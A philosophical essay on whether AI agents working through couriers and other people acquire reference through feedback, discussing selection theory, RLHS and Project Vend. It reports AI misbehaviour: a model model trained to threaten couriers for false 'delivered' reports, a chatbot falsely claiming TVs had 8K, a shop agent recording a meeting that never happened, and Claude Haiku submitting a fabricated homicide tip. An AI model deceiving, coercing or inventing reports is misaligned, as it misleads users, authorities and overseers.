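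More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text may sometimes be enough without any judges. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the position on the board, and when researchers flipped a piece in that record, its predictions changed to match the altered board. A transcript is a kind of report, so an agent might conceivably learn who lives where from years of dispatch records, each an address followed by "delivered" or "returned to depot". But dispatch records are much messier than Othello, which has strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this kind of result only in limited domains.

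### Is the courier another subsystem?

In the blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model used to turn instructions into commands for a robot body gains no new reference "merely because another subsystem moves through the world". The same seems to apply to a model that uses a courier, who also moves through the world in response to text the model has produced.

The remark does apply to him if nothing ever comes back. He could deliver a thousand parcels, and the model's states would be exactly as they would have been if he had thrown them all in the river. Successes that leave no trace in the model cannot have selected anything in it. (The model may still have states about flats and parcels from its earlier training. The remark denies only that the body adds to them.)

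But the post contrasts a merely attached body with newer models for robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of the robot's own position and movements. Training preserves at least some of these models' internal states because those states help the system choose actions that work. So the courier resembles the body of one of these newer robots if his successes and failures ever enter the model's training, and otherwise he resembles the merely attached body.

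Unlike a robot body, a person who reports outcomes to the agent chooses his words, and he may misreport for his own reasons, such as wanting to go home early. A faulty sensor in a robot's wrist can also give a wrong reading, but it has no motive for doing so.

### Whether a report only borrows its connection

Florin Cojocariu thinks that selection through people's judgements cannot do what Coelho Mollo and Millière want it to do. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), he points out that theories based on selection history gained their credibility from animal cases. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so the frog's detector is shaped directly by the world. A language model's training favours text that human raters approve of. The raters know the world, but the model receives from them only a number attached to a piece of text. Cojocariu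 concludes that the model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from the raters".

He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, so it stops firing if the fly disappears. Real fires are among the distant causes of what a model writes about fire, but no fire controls the model's states now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because going outside would kill them. The model keeps recommending that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

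An honest courier's report answers part of this. The courier reports on something that the agent's own message led to, whereas a rater compares an answer with what she already believes, and can do so even if the answer has no effect on the world. If the parcel isn't at flat 12, the courier doesn't write "delivered", much as the detector doesn't fire without a fly. An agent that sent people outside for air on Mars would soon get reports of serious harm.

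This does not satisfy all of Cojocariu's demands. He thinks selection explains content only where the creature's own life depends on getting things right, and the agent loses nothing if the parcel goes missing. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask for less, since they let learning and training count. Cojocariu also holds that reference rests on an organism's felt encounters with things before it has words for them, which couriers cannot supply. His point about borrowing is harder to dismiss, even for someone who rejects these demands. If the agent is connected to flat 12 through what the courier tells it, that connection depends on the courier's honesty.

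### Changing the conversation and changing the model

When the courier writes "delivered", the agent's software adds his message to the text that the model processes at its next step. This changes the model's output. For example, the model tells the woman that her parcel has come and crosses off the task. But the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text, stay the same, so the courier's message has no effect on a new conversation that doesn't include it.

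Training changes the model's parameters. Developers might collect thousands of requests and the reports that followed, then adjust the model so that it more often writes the kind of request that led to "delivered". A report helps to select the model's states, in the ordinary sense of "select", only after such training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, though, that something like selection may also happen within a conversation. A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. Some experiments found that networks of this type had developed a procedure much like training, which ran while they processed their input. So if a conversation contains ten addresses and a report on each delivery, the reports may favour internal activity that tracks where people live. An internal state could then have a function only for that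 conversation. This is speculative, and a model that receives a single "delivered" at the end of a job hardly has a set of examples to learn from.

The agent's notes are an intermediate case. Suppose it keeps a file of addresses and deletes any address for which someone reports "not known here". After a year, the woman's entry is still there because parcels sent to flat 12 reached her. The entry has its own selection history, even though nobody has changed the model.

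Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what carries the content in systems that combine a model with memory and tools. It might be the model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system or an extended loop of tool use. They suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. This fits the address file, where the entry can get its content from last year's couriers, while whatever in the model responds to the word "flat" gets its content from training.

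### A false "delivered"

Suppose the courier leaves the parcel in his van and writes "delivered" anyway. If his message affects only the conversation, the agent has a false note that the parcel is in flat 12. The note has to be about flat 12 to be false, so it still refers to flat 12 despite the lie. The agent can correct the note when the woman complains.

False reports can do more damage in training, because training rewards the report rather than the delivery. Suppose the invented courier delivers with probability *c* = 0.838 if the address is right and never corrects a wrong one. Suppose also that the agent still receives a "delivered" report after a failure with probability *f*, whatever caused the failure. A request then earns a "delivered" report with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*f* if the address is right and *f* if it is wrong, so a right address raises the probability by *c*(1 −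 *f*).

The value of accuracy shrank in the same way when the courier repaired mistakes, with *r* in place of *f*. If the courier lies about one failure in five, the right address raises the chance of a reward by 0.670. If he lies about nine in ten, it raises the chance by only 0.084. A courier who repairs nine wrong addresses in ten has the same effect on training, although his customers get their parcels.

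Random lies weaken the selection for accurate addresses, but they do not make training favour anything else. A worse problem arises when the agent's wording affects how often people lie to it. Suppose a polite request gets the parcel delivered with probability 0.838, and couriers report a failed delivery as "delivered" with probability *f* = 0.1. The polite request then gets a report of "delivered" with probability 0.854. A request that threatens a complaint makes some couriers less willing to deliver, so the probability of delivery falls to 0.75, but it also frightens others into covering up their failures, so *f* rises to 0.6. The threatening request gets a report of "delivered" with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. Training on reports therefore favours the threatening request, even though it gets fewer parcels delivered.

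After enough of this training, the best explanation of the agent's threats is that they produce the word "delivered". On a theory based on selection history, the agent's goal would then be the report. In general, there is little reason to suspect that an agent only ever aims at people's compliance, but training of this sort would provide some. The agent's belief about the address could remain about the woman's flat even if its goal shifted to the report. Even with the threats, the right address raises the chance of a reward by 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, so the state that tracks where she lives still helps the agent get rewarded.

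If every report is true, reports and deliveries always go together, so one might worry that nothing distinguishes the two goals. A defender of the theory can answer that the requests produced reports by getting parcels delivered, so the deliveries explain the reports and not the reverse. The defender can't give this answer for the threats.

### Feedback before and after the consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem in chatbots that advise customers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people usually judge a chatbot's answers straight after the conversation, so their judgements depend on what they expect to happen, which the chatbot can influence. As with the woman and her boiler, the advice helps or harms only through what the person then decides to do.

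Their remedy is to show evaluators the consequences before they give feedback. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the customer does and what comes of it. Liang and colleagues trained one version of a chatbot on immediate feedback and another on this hindsight feedback, with a language model also playing the evaluator. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' real benefit fell. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback told the customer that none did.

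The researchers then tested both versions on 200 people recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked about features that only the chatbot could access, and decided whether to buy. Participants then rated the service from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers scored true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

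| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots have almost the same values in the first row, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the immediate rating and true utility for that chatbot, but they did find one for the other. A reward that does not vary with the outcome cannot reinforce states for contributing to it, so the timing of feedback can affect the function of a chatbot's states.

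The experiment doesn't show that hindsight feedback connects a model to real televisions. Nobody bought anything during training, and the simulated outcomes depended on a table of product features. If the chatbot's states are about televisions, that content must come from somewhere else, perhaps from its earlier training on human text. The simulation did provide an outcome that the chatbot could not make look better through persuasion. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. This gives the agent with the parcel a reason to prefer a report from the woman after she has opened the parcel over a report from a courier who has just read a threat.

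### Agents already at work

When an agent already works through people, we can ask whether anyone acted on its message, whether it learned the result, and whether that result changed the agent.

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic's office-shop trial, people restocked the shop when the agent asked. Customers could report delays to the agent over Slack, an office messaging service, and it kept notes on the shop's balances. Yet Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from its mistakes. When an employee questioned a staff discount in a shop whose customers were nearly all staff, the agent announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. The complaint had changed the conversation without changing the model. Anthropic mentioned reinforcement learning on business decisions only as a possibility for the longer term.

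The agent could also record outcomes in its notes that nobody had reported. It promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer, and then tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security staff. It later wrote notes about a meeting with security that never took place. Such an entry has no link, even an indirect one, to a real event, so past outcomes can shape the content of an agent's notes only where real reports produced them.

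Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used newer models and better tools. The agent now had to check prices and delivery times before it quoted them, and the business rarely had a week in which it lost money. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and Anthropic still had not trained a model specifically to run a shop.

This time the results did change the agent, but only through the people who ran the trial. After the agent sold goods at a loss, these people altered its inventory system to show what it had paid for each item. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that designers' choices can amount to selection, at least to the extent that they do for other artefacts. If so, the losses on earlier sales gave the display the function of carrying information about costs. But that function belongs to a tool that the model consults, and those sales did not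 shape the model's own parameters.

RentAHuman is harder to judge. In *RentAHuman.ai*, Pereira (2026) describes how agents can post jobs there, choose workers and pay them. But the site's profiles show only that people have offered to work, not that anyone has acted on an agent's message, and the home page doesn't give a number of completed tasks beside the profiles.

The site's procedure for reporting outcomes is stricter than accepting a courier's one-word message. Whoever posts a task specifies what proof they want, and the site holds the payment until they have reviewed and approved it. A photograph of the parcel beside the number 12 is harder to fake than the word "delivered". But the rule also gives the worker a reason to make the proof look convincing, whether or not they did the job. If an agent reviews the photograph, the photograph may change what the agent does next, but it changes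 the model only if developers later use it for training.

In another case, nobody acted on the message. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the site, although the site contained no description of the killer.

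The tip was marked as spam. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), so they had no result to send back. Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. This may well change later models, but it will do so because Anthropic disapproved of the tip, not because of anything that happened in the murder case.

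The tip did not succeed, so success cannot explain what its words referred to. The name of the street still referred to the street, because the model had taken it from the police site, and whoever wrote the site knew which street it was. "The description" referred to nothing, like "Sarah" in the office shop, and this would have been true even if a detective had read the tip and driven straight to the street.
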